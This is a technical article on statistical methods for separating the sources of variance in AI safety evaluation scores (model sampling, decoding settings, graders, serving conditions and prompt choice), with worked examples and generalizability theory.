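# Sources of variance in AI safety evaluation scores: model, sampler, grader and infrastructure

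## What a safety score is and what can change it

A safety evaluation of a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) measures how the model handles requests it should not fulfil. The evaluator sends the model a set of prompts, many of which ask for something dangerous or illegal, and reports the percentage of answers that were refusals or the percentage that were harmful. Developers publish these percentages when they release a model. Researchers use them to rank models and decide whether an attack or a defence works.

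The percentage depends on many things besides the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, warns readers against comparing its scores directly with those in earlier cards, because policies, graders and datasets change over time. MLCommons' *Claude 3.5 Haiku 20241022 (API)*, a results page for one model on the AILuminate safety benchmark, carries a similar notice, with three examples of sources of uncertainty: the sampling of prompts, errors by the grading model, and differences between a system's responses to the same prompt. Neither notice estimates how much any single cause contributes.

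### From one request to a percentage

An evaluation *item* is a single test prompt, such as a request for a phishing email that imitates a bank. Before the request reaches the model, software wraps it in a chat template, the fixed markup that shows where the user's words begin and end. The software may also put a system prompt in front, which contains the developer's standing instructions.

The model takes in all of this text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. For example, it might give "Sorry" a probability of 0.7 and "Sure" 0.3. A separate routine, the sampler, then picks one token according to the *decoding settings*, the best known of which is temperature. At temperature 1 the sampler uses the model's probabilities unchanged, so it picks "Sorry" 70% of the time. Lower temperatures favour the likelier tokens, and at temperature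 zero the sampler always takes the most probable one, which is called *greedy decoding*. Another setting, top-p, limits the draw to the most probable tokens, keeping just enough of them for their probabilities to reach a chosen total. The chosen token is added to the text and the model computes new probabilities. This repeats until the response ends or reaches a length limit.

A *grader*, which many papers call the judge, then labels the response as refusal or compliance, or as safe or harmful. The grader can be a program, a classifier or a second language model. The evaluator repeats these steps for every item and averages the labels.

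The meaning of that average depends on the label. The *refusal rate* is the share of responses in which the model declines. The *harm rate* is the share that the grader labels harmful, which papers call the attack success rate when the prompts are adversarial. A response can be both a refusal and harmful, so the two rates are not complements. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) describes a case in which the model declined to name an injection dose that the user had asked for, then described in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's headline figure for harmful requests is therefore a "harmless response rate", the share of prompts where the response did not facilitate the requested harm. This equals one minus the harm rate, whether or not the model said it was refusing. For benign prompts on touchy subjects, the company reports refusals instead, and a lower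 figure is better.

An attack success rate also depends on whether it counts attempts or scenarios. The same card reports a test in which an automated attacker tried to smuggle instructions into a coding agent's work, with 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Without extra detectors for such attacks, 9.26% of the attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios (78%). Both figures are attack success rates from the same runs. *Position* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026), a critique of how the field tests safety, points out that "at least one" counts are also vulnerable to grader error, because every additional response is another chance for the grader to mistake a failed attack for a successful one.

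### Random variation and bias

An evaluator who repeats the whole procedure will usually get a slightly different percentage, because part of the error changes with each repetition. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement science, defines random error as the component that varies unpredictably in replicate measurements. It defines systematic error as the component that stays constant or varies predictably, and *bias* as an estimate of systematic error. Averaging over more repetitions reduces random error but not systematic error, which an evaluator can subtract if its size is known.

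Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, illustrates bias with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. A grader that counts any procedural detail as harmful is biased in the same way. Grading ten times as many responses will make the estimated harm rate more precise, but the estimate will still be too high.

A thermometer reading can be checked against a true temperature, but Beyer and colleagues point out that no universally valid definition of harmfulness exists. A grader can therefore be biased only relative to a standard that the evaluator names. Anthropic calls its grading "deliberately conservative" and says that many of the flagged responses actively discouraged drug use. That strictness isn't an error given the company's purpose, which is to catch many kinds of failure. But anyone who reads the figure as the share of responses that would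 really help a person do harm will overestimate that share.

Whether an error is random or systematic also depends on what the evaluator repeats. If one grader labels everything, its biases shift every repetition in the same direction. If the evaluator draws several graders from a pool, their biases vary, and averaging over graders reduces the resulting error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) builds a framework on this distinction between noise that averaging reduces and sensitivity to design choices. In Messing's simulations, conventional 95% confidence intervals contain the true value less often as the number of items grows, because the intervals narrow while the error from using one particular grader and prompt stays the same.

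### Model, sampler, grader and infrastructure

The sources of variation are easiest to tell apart by asking what the evaluator holds fixed and what changes.

The **model's randomness** is the spread of its output distribution at a stated reference setting, such as temperature 1 with no tokens excluded, or the setting ordinary users get. The evaluator measures it by sending the same item many times at that setting and comparing the responses. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation between answers to a fixed question "prediction noise". With only one response per item, an evaluator can't measure this variation and can easily misjudge an item. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a study of how refusals change with random seed and temperature, reports that a single response misclassifies 7.6% of prompts.

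The **sampler's contribution** is the change in the score's average, spread or both when the decoding settings move away from the reference and everything else stays fixed. Wang notes that averaging over many responses doesn't change the expected score, and neither does fixing the random seed (the number that starts the sampler's sequence of draws). Lowering the temperature or taking a majority vote does change the expected score, so the result is steadier but measures a different quantity. Lowering the temperature is therefore a poor way to remove noise.

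A single run cannot separate the model's effect from the sampler's, because each response depends on both. In the phishing example, the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.7 and "Sure" 0.3. At temperature 0.5, the sampler in effect squares these probabilities and rescales them, which gives 84% for "Sorry" and 16% for "Sure". A second model that assigns 0.84 and 0.16 would open with "Sure" equally often at temperature 1. Even a thousand responses from each would not show that the first model is much more likely to comply when both run at the same temperature. One response per item is even less informative, because differences between responses then also reflect differences between items. To separate model from sampler, the evaluator needs repeated responses at the reference setting and at another setting.

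The choice of reference is a convention, and a greedy reference is a bad one for this purpose because it removes the model's randomness by construction. The model in the example would refuse every time, even though it gives "Sure" a 30% probability. Beyer and colleagues report that greedy decoding is nonetheless the dominant setup in research on attacks and defences, and argue that it makes models look safer than they are in ordinary use.

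The **grader's contribution** is the change in score when the same grader, or a different one, labels the same response again. An evaluator can isolate this contribution completely because a stored response does not change. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, ran its scoring procedure three times on identical outputs, and the scores barely changed for most models.

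That is reassuring about one grader's consistency, but another grader might still disagree. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector rather than a safety test, measured both kinds of variation on the same scale. Ten reruns of a single grader gave an average standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054 per response, depending on the metric, while three different graders gave 0.100 to 0.221. Variance from the grader also includes the effect of how its instructions are worded. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), DeepSeek V3's harm rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across twelve versions of the instructions, all given to the same grading model.

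The **infrastructure's contribution** is the variation in scores that remains when the model, prompt, decoding settings and grader are the same and only the serving conditions (the hardware, the software that runs the model, and the load on the server) differ. Even greedy decoding is not fully repeatable in practice, because tiny rounding differences can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. *InfiCoEvalChain* (2026), a proposal for spreading evaluations over many independent machines, treats every reported score as one draw from a distribution for reasons like this. However, it groups hardware and inference parameters under "configuration", so it does not separate the sampler from the infrastructure.

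Some real cases are hard to classify. Gray Swan, the security firm that ran the coding attacks for Anthropic, found that earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had let the model reason before answering, because the default behaviour of Anthropic's interface had changed and the test code had not set the option explicitly. To the evaluator, this would have looked like an infrastructure effect because the same code produced different behaviour, but the cause was the unspecified setting.

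Quantization, which stores a model's internal numbers at lower precision to save memory, is harder to classify. When Beyer and colleagues ran an automated attack on the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it succeeded 77% of the time at the usual precision and 71% of the time with 8-bit numbers. An evaluator who chooses the 8-bit version is arguably testing a different model. But if a hosting company switches to it under the same model name, the evaluator can only treat the change as part of the infrastructure.

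### Items and wording

A division into those four sources would still be incomplete, because all of them take the prompts as given.

The **choice of items** can reverse a conclusion. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems. The fine-tuned model was harmful much less often than the original on the SORRY-Bench prompts, but more often on the BeaverTails-Intent prompts. Someone who ran only SORRY-Bench would have concluded that the mathematics training made the model safer, and someone who ran only BeaverTails-Intent would have concluded that it made the model less safe.

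Whether the choice of test items counts as a source of error depends on what the score is meant to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates "benchmark accuracy", performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider population of similar questions. If only benchmark accuracy matters, the items are fixed and contribute no uncertainty. NIST's announcement of the publication, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly on benchmark accuracy but not on generalized accuracy.

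Safety evaluations are nearly always meant to measure how a model responds to the wider population of prompts, since nobody expects real users to type the benchmark's exact sentences. Small datasets make that estimate very uncertain. Beyer and colleagues report that datasets usually contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and calculate that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 41.7% to 58.3%.

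**Prompt wording** covers the phrasing of the request and all the text around it, including any system prompt. A rewording belongs here only if it leaves the task the same; a paraphrase that asks for something milder is a new item. The surrounding text alone can have a large effect. On Anthropic's harmful requests, Fable 5.1 had a harmless response rate of 94.67% through the API with no system prompt, and 99.53% on the consumer site with its system prompt. The rate of harmful responses was therefore more than ten times lower on the consumer site, at 0.47% compared with 5.33%. In the Llama experiment by Beyer and colleagues, the system message had the opposite effect, and removing it cut the attack's success rate from 77% to 47%. The results don't conflict, because the models, prompts and system messages were different, but they do mean that there is no standard correction for the presence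 of a system prompt.

The discussion so far treats the model's weights as fixed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found surprising variance in safety results after seemingly inconsequential changes to the fine-tuning setup. A claim about a training method therefore needs results from several trained models, but this variance doesn't affect a claim about one released model, because its weights are fixed.

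### Why the division matters

Each source of variance has its own remedy, and applying a remedy to the wrong source mostly wastes money. Collecting more responses per item averages out the model's randomness. Fixing and publishing the decoding settings addresses variation from the sampler, and controlling the serving conditions addresses variation from the infrastructure. Variation from the grader calls for several graders or a check against human labels. More items help with variation from item choice, but adding items "does nothing if the problem is rater disagreement", according to the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter.

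## Statistical methods for dividing the variance

An evaluator has to know how large each source of variance is to pick the right remedy. The simplest method divides the variance into differences between items and differences between responses to the same item. Methods that deal with graders and servers extend this division.

### Items and responses

Let a label be 1 if a response is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Suppose for now that the grader makes no mistakes and the server adds no variation. Each item *i* then has a probability $p_i$ that the model's next response to it will be harmful. If the evaluator draws an item at random and collects one response, the law of total variance splits the variance of the label $Y$ in two:

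$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}(p_i) + \operatorname{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]$$

The first term is the variance between items, and the second is the average variance within items. A yes/no outcome with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is zero for an item the model always refuses and highest, at 0.25, for an item it complies with half the time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied this law to language model evaluations, and Wang later named the two parts data variance and prediction variance.

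A hypothetical test has 400 prompts. The model never complies with 340 of them, complies half the time with each of another 40, and always complies with the remaining 20. Every compliance counts as harmful.

| Items | Probability of harm | Variance within the item | Squared distance from the mean of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Average over all 400 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.065 |

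The harm rate is 10%, so the total variance of the yes/no harm label is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Of this, 0.025 is variance within items and 0.065 is variance between items.

The standard error of the harm rate is the square root of the variance per item divided by the number of items. With one response per item, that is √(0.09/400), or 1.5 percentage points. Ten responses per item divide only the within-item variance by ten, so the standard error falls to √(0.0675/400), or 1.3 points. Even an unlimited number of responses would reduce it only to 1.27 points.

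Many evaluators instead rerun the same prompts several times and report how much the score moves. In the example, this gives √(0.025/400), or 0.79 points, which leaves out the variance between items because the items never change. This figure correctly describes how much the score would vary if the same 400 prompts were run again, but it is far too small for harmful requests in general. It gives a 95% interval of 8.5% to 11.5%, when the interval should be 7.1% to 12.9%.

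The opposite mistake is to use the usual formula, the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions, when the target is accuracy on the fixed benchmark. NIST's announcement of its statistical report shows that this gives intervals that are too wide. In the example, the formula would give 1.5 points instead of the correct 0.79.

The benefit of repeated responses depends on how the probabilities are spread. In Miller's illustration they are uniform between 0 and 1, so two thirds of the variance lies within items, and repeated responses can remove all of that portion. In the 400-prompt test, repeated responses can remove at most 28% of the variance, because the model behaves the same way every time on 360 of the items.

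### Estimating the two parts from data

In practice, an evaluator doesn't know the probabilities. With one response per item, the evaluator can estimate only the total variance of 0.09. With several responses per item, the variance of the items' average scores overstates the variance between items, because each average still contains some luck. With two responses per item, it would be about 0.0775 instead of 0.065.

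The correction is to estimate the within-item variance, divide it by the number of responses per item, and subtract the result. Adding items does not remove the upward bias, because every item contributes the same bias. Wang tested this on differences between two models on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. With five responses per question and no correction, the estimated variance between questions was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

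Evaluators can also estimate the variance between runs more precisely by using the individual labels instead of the final scores. With five complete runs, the standard deviation of the final scores is based on only five numbers, while averaging the within-item variances uses the repeated responses to every item. In Wang's simulation of 100 items with five responses each, the estimate from the final scores had about 500 times the variance of the item-level estimate.

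All these formulas assume that the evaluator drew the items independently. Safety datasets often break this assumption by including several paraphrases of one request. Suppose the 400 prompts were 100 requests in four wordings each, and the model was equally likely to comply with each wording of a request. The between-item variance would then be divided by 100 instead of 400, and the standard error would rise from 1.5 points to 2.7.

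Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which adds up the correlations within each group of related items. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles paraphrases by resampling whole questions, so all the wordings of a question enter or leave the sample together.

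### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory extends the two-part split to any number of sources. It comes from educational testing, where a student's mark depends on the essay question and the rater as well as the student. According to Brennan's (1992) teaching module *Generalizability Theory*, the first comprehensive treatment was *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, a 1972 book by Lee Cronbach and three colleagues.

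In the theory, each source of variation is called a facet, though statisticians more often call it a factor. Two factors are *crossed* if every level of one occurs with every level of the other, as when three graders all label the same responses. One factor is *nested* in another if each of its levels occurs with only one level of the other. Responses are nested in items, since the third response to a phishing prompt has no special connection to the third response to a prompt about explosives. An *interaction* is an effect that depends on the combination of factor levels. For example, a grader who is strict only about drug questions produces an item-by-grader interaction.

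A factor is *random* if its levels stand for a larger population and *fixed* if the evaluator cares only about the levels used. The choice depends on what the evaluator wants to claim, and the data can't settle it. Brennan illustrates its effect with an invented example in which students write essays on three questions and the same two raters mark every essay. The variance of the students' true averages is 0.25, and the error variance that affects their ranking is 0.09. The generalizability coefficient, which is the share of variance that reflects real differences between students, is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09), or 0.74.

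If a second investigator cares only about these three essay questions, a student's particular strength on one of them counts as part of what the test measures, and the coefficient rises to 0.88. The essays and marks are the same, but this higher coefficient doesn't support conclusions about other questions.

Brennan's coefficient applies to rankings. If the level of each score matters, as it does for a published harm rate, the error also includes the average difficulty of the questions and the average strictness of the raters. This raises the error variance from 0.09 to 0.12. An evaluation can therefore rank models fairly well even when all its harm rates are wrong.

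A generalizability study, or G-study, estimates the variance components. A decision study, or D-study, uses them to project the error of a design that nobody has run yet, dividing each component by the number of levels that the design averages over. Brennan uses this method to compare two ways of getting six marks per student. The coefficient is 0.74 if the same two raters mark all three questions and 0.76 if each question gets its own pair, because the second design averages the raters' quirks over six people instead of two.

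### A model for a safety evaluation

For one tested model, the main factors are items, responses, graders, repeated grader calls and serving conditions. Let $Y$ be the label that grader *g* gives on call *c* to response *r*, which the model produced for item *i* under serving condition *s*:

$$Y_{isrgc} = \mu + I_i + S_s + (IS)_{is} + R_{r(is)} + G_g + (IG)_{ig} + (RG)_{rg(is)} + E_{isrgc}$$

Here $\mu$ is the harm rate averaged over everything, and every other term is a deviation from it. The subscript $r(is)$ means that responses are nested within an item and a serving condition. Statisticians call this a *mixed model* when some terms are random and others fixed. The equation omits interactions between graders and servers, on the assumption that a grader sees only the text of a response.

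Each term needs its own kind of replication:

| Term | What it captures | What the evaluator has to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Item, $I$ | Some requests draw more harmful responses than others | Many items, with at least two responses each |
| Serving condition, $S$ | The average score differs between servers | The same items under at least two conditions |
| Item × serving, $IS$ | A change of server affects some items more than others | At least two responses per item under each condition |
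| Response, $R$ | The model answers the same item differently each time | At least two responses per item and condition, with at least two graders labelling each |
| Grader, $G$ | Some graders are stricter overall | At least two graders labelling the same responses |
| Item × grader, $IG$ | A grader is strict about some requests only | At least two graders and at least two responses per item |
| Response × grader, $RG$ | Graders disagree about a particular response | At least two graders, each labelling the response twice or more |
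| Repeated call, $E$ | A grader changes its own label | At least two calls by the same grader on one stored response |

"At least two" is the minimum needed to compute an estimate, and good estimates need more. Even the minimum requires 1,600 responses and 6,400 grader calls for 400 items, so Messing recommends a small pilot study in which everything is crossed.

If an evaluation leaves out one kind of replication, some variance terms can't be separated. For example, if every grader labels each response only once, the evaluator can't tell lasting disagreement between graders from a grader's own inconsistency. This does little harm if the real evaluation will also use one call per grader, because the combined term will be the right size. It matters if the evaluator wants to know whether extra calls per grader would help.

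Replicates also have to be newly generated, not stored copies of earlier outputs. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had nine grading models score answers on general quality benchmarks three times each. At first, 99.8% of the repeated scores were byte-identical copies because the service relaying the requests was returning stored replies. Analysing those data would have made the graders appear almost perfectly consistent.

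In a small pilot reported in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a grader's scores did not change between two runs, which gave a reliability of 1.000. A bad grader that made the same mistakes in both runs would have had the same reliability. The paper therefore varies the wording of the grading instructions, which can expose variation that repeated calls can't.

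With the components in hand, the D-study rule gives the variance of the harm rate for any crossed design with $n_i$ items, $n_s$ serving conditions, $n_r$ responses per item and condition, $n_g$ graders and $n_c$ calls:

$$\frac{\sigma^2_I}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_S}{n_s} + \frac{\sigma^2_{IS}}{n_i n_s} + \frac{\sigma^2_R}{n_i n_s n_r} + \frac{\sigma^2_G}{n_g} + \frac{\sigma^2_{IG}}{n_i n_g} + \frac{\sigma^2_{RG}}{n_i n_s n_r n_g} + \frac{\sigma^2_E}{n_i n_s n_r n_g n_c}$$

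Six of the eight terms shrink as the number of items grows. The terms for the serving condition and the grader do not.

### Estimation

The oldest way to estimate the components is analysis of variance (ANOVA). The evaluator computes a *mean square* for each source, which measures how much the averages for that source vary. The evaluator then writes the expected value of each mean square in terms of the unknown components, sets it equal to the computed value, and solves the equations.

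In the 400-prompt test with ten responses per item, the expected mean square within items is the within-item variance, 0.025. The mean square between items is ten times the variance of the item averages. Its expected value is the within-item variance plus ten times the between-item variance, or 0.675. Subtracting 0.025 and dividing by ten gives the between-item variance, 0.065. Similarly, the expected mean square for graders is the noise variance plus the product of the grader variance and the number of responses each grader labelled.

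ANOVA doesn't assume any particular distribution, but its equations are simple only when the design is balanced. *Restricted maximum likelihood* (REML) can handle the gaps in real evaluations, which occur when a server times out or a grader returns something unusable. Maximum likelihood finds the variance components that make the observed labels most probable, usually assuming normally distributed effects. The plain version treats the estimated averages as if they were known exactly, which makes the variance estimates too small. REML first removes the averages from the data, then fits the components to what remains.

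In the ordinary formula for a variance, plain maximum likelihood divides by *n* and REML divides by *n* − 1. The difference is negligible with thousands of items, but with three graders, maximum likelihood would underestimate their variance by a third. In a balanced design, REML and ANOVA give the same answer as long as none of the ANOVA estimates is negative.

### Why a grader's bias does not shrink with more items

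A grader with a constant bias adds the same expected error to every label, so averaging over more items can't remove it.

The same thing happens when the evaluator picks one grader from a pool. If the graders' average strictness in the 400-prompt test has a standard deviation of three points, the standard error with one grader, ignoring interactions, is √(0.09/400 + 0.03²), or 3.4 points. Using ten times as many prompts reduces it only to 3.0 points, while using three graders with the original 400 prompts reduces it to 2.3.

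Having three graders label every response triples the grading cost. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper method in which graders take turns. With five graders and one response per item, the first grader labels items 1, 6, 11 and so on, the second starts at item 2, and each labels 80 of the 400 items. The evaluator pays for 400 labels, the same as with one grader, but each grader's bias has equal weight in the average.

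Their model treats each grader's bias as a fixed constant and defines the biases so that they add up to zero over the pool. If the evaluator uses $K$ graders out of $K_{tot}$, and the same ones for every item, the bias contributes

$$\frac{\sigma^2_\gamma}{K} \cdot \frac{K_{tot}-K}{K_{tot}-1}$$

to the variance of the score, where $\sigma^2_\gamma$ is the spread of the biases. This becomes exactly zero when the whole pool takes part. Taking turns achieves the same thing without having every grader read every response.

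Zhu and colleagues tested the idea on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions that measures general quality, not safety. They collected ten conversations per question from each of three models and had five graders score each conversation from 1 to 10. With one conversation per question and one grader, the grader's bias made up more than 94% of the variance of the final score.

They then compared three ways of using five grader calls per question: having all five graders score one conversation, giving each of five conversations a randomly chosen grader, or giving each of five conversations a different grader. With the components estimated for Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, their formulas give variances of 0.0070, 0.0067 and 0.0044 respectively, excluding variance from the choice of questions. Scoring one conversation five times removes the bias but samples the model's behaviour only once.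 Random assignment samples more behaviour but can use some graders more often than others. Assigning each grader one conversation avoids both problems.

Rotating graders eliminates only each grader's deviation from the pool's average. If all five graders mistake a detailed refusal for help, rotating them will not reduce the error in the score.

### Three models from 2026

Messing, Zhu and colleagues, and NIST all published variance models for AI evaluation in 2026, and they don't divide up the same thing.

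Messing's variance model covers grading in the most detail. It treats items, prompt wordings and five two-way interactions as random effects. Temperature and the choice of grader model are fixed, because evaluators choose graders deliberately and don't sample them. Messing fits this with REML and uses D-studies to compare designs. In the safety application, however, each "item" is a prompt together with one stored response, so the item term includes the tested model's randomness. In the 400-prompt example, that term would be 0.09, and the analysis couldn't show that 0.025 of it came from the tested model changing its answer.

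Zhu and colleagues separate response variance from item variance but put all interactions into the residual, so if a grader is harsh only about certain requests, that harshness looks like noise.

Zhu and colleagues also treat graders differently from Messing, although both use the word "fixed". Zhu and colleagues treat the grader pool as complete, so using all of it leaves no grader variance. Messing's projected intervals still allow for new graders. Messing acknowledges that these intervals are too wide when the target is a fixed panel, covering the true value 99% to 100% of the time instead of 95%.

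NIST's model is a *generalized linear mixed model*, which describes the probability of success on a transformed scale rather than the label itself. It estimates a latent ability for each language model and a difficulty for each question, and splits the variance into between-question and within-question parts. NIST fitted it to the results of 22 language models on three capability benchmarks. The models averaged about 83% on both word problems about tables and judgements of logical validity, but the variance was split differently. They were more consistent on each individual table question than on each logic question, and the table questions differed more from one another.

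NIST's two-part split doesn't separate out the grader's variance, which is reasonable for questions with an answer key but not for most safety tests. None of the three divisions isolates the serving condition. Zhu and colleagues' division is the best starting point for a safety evaluation because it separates the tested model from the grader, but it would need Messing's item-by-grader term.

### Where the estimates are weak

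**Linear models and yes/no labels.** A linear model assumes that effects add up, which can't be quite right for probabilities because a grader can't be three percentage points more lenient on an item whose harm rate is already zero. Logistic models avoid this problem by using log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which has no upper or lower limit. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter starts from a logistic model because independent effects add up on the log-odds scale.

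However, changing the scale can change which components exist. Suppose a strict grader adds exactly 1 to the log-odds of a harmful label on every item. The probability of a harmful label then rises from 50% to 73% on one item and from 2% to 5% on another. The logistic model has no item-by-grader interaction here, but a linear model fitted to the same labels does, because the shift is 23 percentage points on the first item and 3 on the second. A percentage share of variance therefore means little unless its scale is reported.

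Logistic models also have trouble with safety data. In the 400-prompt test, 340 items have a probability of zero and therefore log-odds of minus infinity, which no normal distribution describes well. Zhu and colleagues concede that a generalized model would be more principled than their linear one, but point out that their variance formula needs only means and variances, whatever the distributions. That defence is fair when estimating the standard error of an average, but weaker when predicting how a particular grader will treat a particular item.

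Another logistic approach, the many-facet Rasch model, estimates how severe each grader is separately from how hard each task is. An evaluator can use it to find and replace a harsh grader, whereas a variance component only describes how much the graders vary as a group. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) uses the Rasch model alongside generalizability theory to study language models that grade essays.

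**Negative estimates.** ANOVA estimates variance components by subtraction, so sampling error can produce a negative estimate, even though a true variance can't be negative. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, follows the usual convention of setting such estimates to zero. REML software normally keeps estimates from going below zero. In either case, a reported zero means that the data couldn't distinguish the component from zero, and the true value may still matter. Because zero is the lowest value a variance can take, the standard likelihood-ratio test of whether a single component is zero gives p-values twice as large as they should be, so it misses some real effects.

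Having very few graders is probably the most serious problem in practice. Three graders provide only three values from which to estimate how graders in general vary, however many responses they label. If their average harm rates have a standard deviation of three points, and graders follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 1.6 to 19 points. With ten graders and the same standard deviation, it would run from 2.1 to 5.5 points.

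Having too few levels of any other factor causes the same problem. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared models on four safety benchmarks, each run inside four kinds of surrounding software, but had only five models left for the analysis. It reports a generalizability coefficient of 0.251 with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879, so the ranking could be worthless or quite dependable.

Reliability estimates also depend on which graders are in the pool. Anand calculated how reliably a single grader could rank systems on MT-Bench if the number of questions were unlimited. The coefficient was 0.600 with all nine graders, including a deliberately weak one, and 0.798 with only the six current models.

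Some researchers treat graders as random. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) does so on the grounds that its raters represent a larger universe of possible raters. That is hard to believe of three commercial models chosen because they were available. It is more honest to treat them as fixed and publish the harm rate under each one, so that readers can see the spread.

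A Bayesian analysis can at least show the uncertainty in each component by giving a range of plausible values instead of one number. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) recommends Bayesian generalized linear models for evaluations that use automated graders, partly because analysts can then assess the tested system and the graders together in one statistical model. With three graders, though, the results will depend heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions.

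**Small tests.** The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean, relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many items are roughly normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, accept this method for benchmarks with thousands of items but argue that it fails for small, specialised ones. The problem is extreme in safety tests when harmful responses are very rare. If a model gives no harmful response to 50 prompts, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though a model with a true harm rate of 5% would produce that result about 8% of the time.

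### Comparing two models on the same items

Most readers of a safety score want to know whether one model is safer than another. If both models answered the same items, the evaluator can subtract their scores item by item and analyse the differences. This is a *paired comparison*. The method is standard in other sciences, and Miller set it out for language models in 2024. For models A and B, the variance of the difference on one item is

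$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B) = \operatorname{Var}(A) + \operatorname{Var}(B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)$$

An unpaired comparison of two models ignores the covariance between their scores. This covariance is usually positive, because the same requests tend to elicit unsafe responses from different models, so ignoring it makes the standard error of the difference too large.

Suppose a new version of the model in the 400-prompt test always refuses 20 of the 40 borderline prompts and is otherwise unchanged. Its harm rate is 7.5%, an improvement of 2.5 points. The label variances are 0.090 for the old version and 0.069 for the new one, and the covariance is 0.055.

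| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Difference divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one response per item | 2.0 points | 1.3 |
| Paired, one response per item | 1.1 points | 2.3 |
| Paired, ten responses per item | 0.63 points | 4.0 |

A ratio above 1.96 counts as significant at the 5% level. The unpaired analysis would therefore miss a real improvement that the paired analysis would probably detect from the same labels.

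Repeated responses help more in a paired comparison than they did for a single score, where ten responses per item only reduced the standard error from 1.5 to 1.3 points. Pairing removes the between-item variance from the 380 items on which the two versions have the same probability, so most of the remaining variance comes from chance differences between responses to the same item. Wang found the same pattern across many capability benchmarks.

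Miller also gives a formula for the smallest true difference that an evaluation can reliably detect. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. In the example, this is 5.6 points for the unpaired analysis, 3.1 for the paired one, and 1.8 for the paired one with ten responses per item. So even with pairing, one response per item is slightly too few to reliably detect an improvement of 2.5 points.

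Pairing requires the results for each item, which many developers don't publish. As a compromise, Miller suggests reporting each model's standard error and the correlation between the two models' item scores, so that readers can calculate the paired error.

A paired comparison also removes the part of a grader's bias that is the same for both models. If a grader adds three points to both models' harm rates, the difference between them doesn't change. But a grader's bias can differ between models. In the MT-Bench data of Zhu and colleagues, it differed by up to about 1.7 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Qwen 2.5 7B ranked itself first out of three, although the other graders' consensus ranked it last.

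This model-by-grader interaction remains after the subtraction, and more items don't reduce it. Anand estimated that with one grader and unlimited items, two systems would still have to differ by 0.40 to 1.09 points on a scale from 0 to 5 for the difference to be detectable. Using several graders lowers that threshold, and changing the question can help even more. When Anand showed graders two answers side by side and asked which was better, the interaction almost vanished, although whichever system came first won 8.6 percentage points more often. That format suits questions of quality but is less useful for safety, where both answers may be harmful and the evaluator needs to know how often that happens.

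An evaluator can check a comparison method by comparing a model with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes such a null test, in which two separate sets of responses come from the same model, so the true difference is zero. A correct 95% interval should exclude zero in about one test out of twenty. If it excludes zero much more often, the analysis has left out a source of variance. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the test can't detect a grader's bias towards one developer's models, which affects both sets of responses equally.

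## Variation from the model's sampling and the decoding settings

In the 400-prompt test, each prompt has a fixed probability of getting a harmful response. In a real model, that probability results from hundreds of token choices, and the decoding settings affect each one.

### From token probabilities to refusals

Suppose the model gives token $k$ the probability $p_k$ at temperature 1. At temperature $T$, the sampler picks that token with probability

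$$q_k = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Temperatures above 1 narrow the gap between likely and unlikely tokens. The table applies the formula to three invented items and shows the probability that a response opens with "Sure", assuming for simplicity that the only other possible opening is "Sorry".

| Temperature | Item A | Item B | Item C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
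| 0.3 | under 0.1% | 6% | 79% | 28% |
| 0.7 | 1.5% | 23% | 64% | 30% |
| 1 | 5% | 30% | 60% | 32% |
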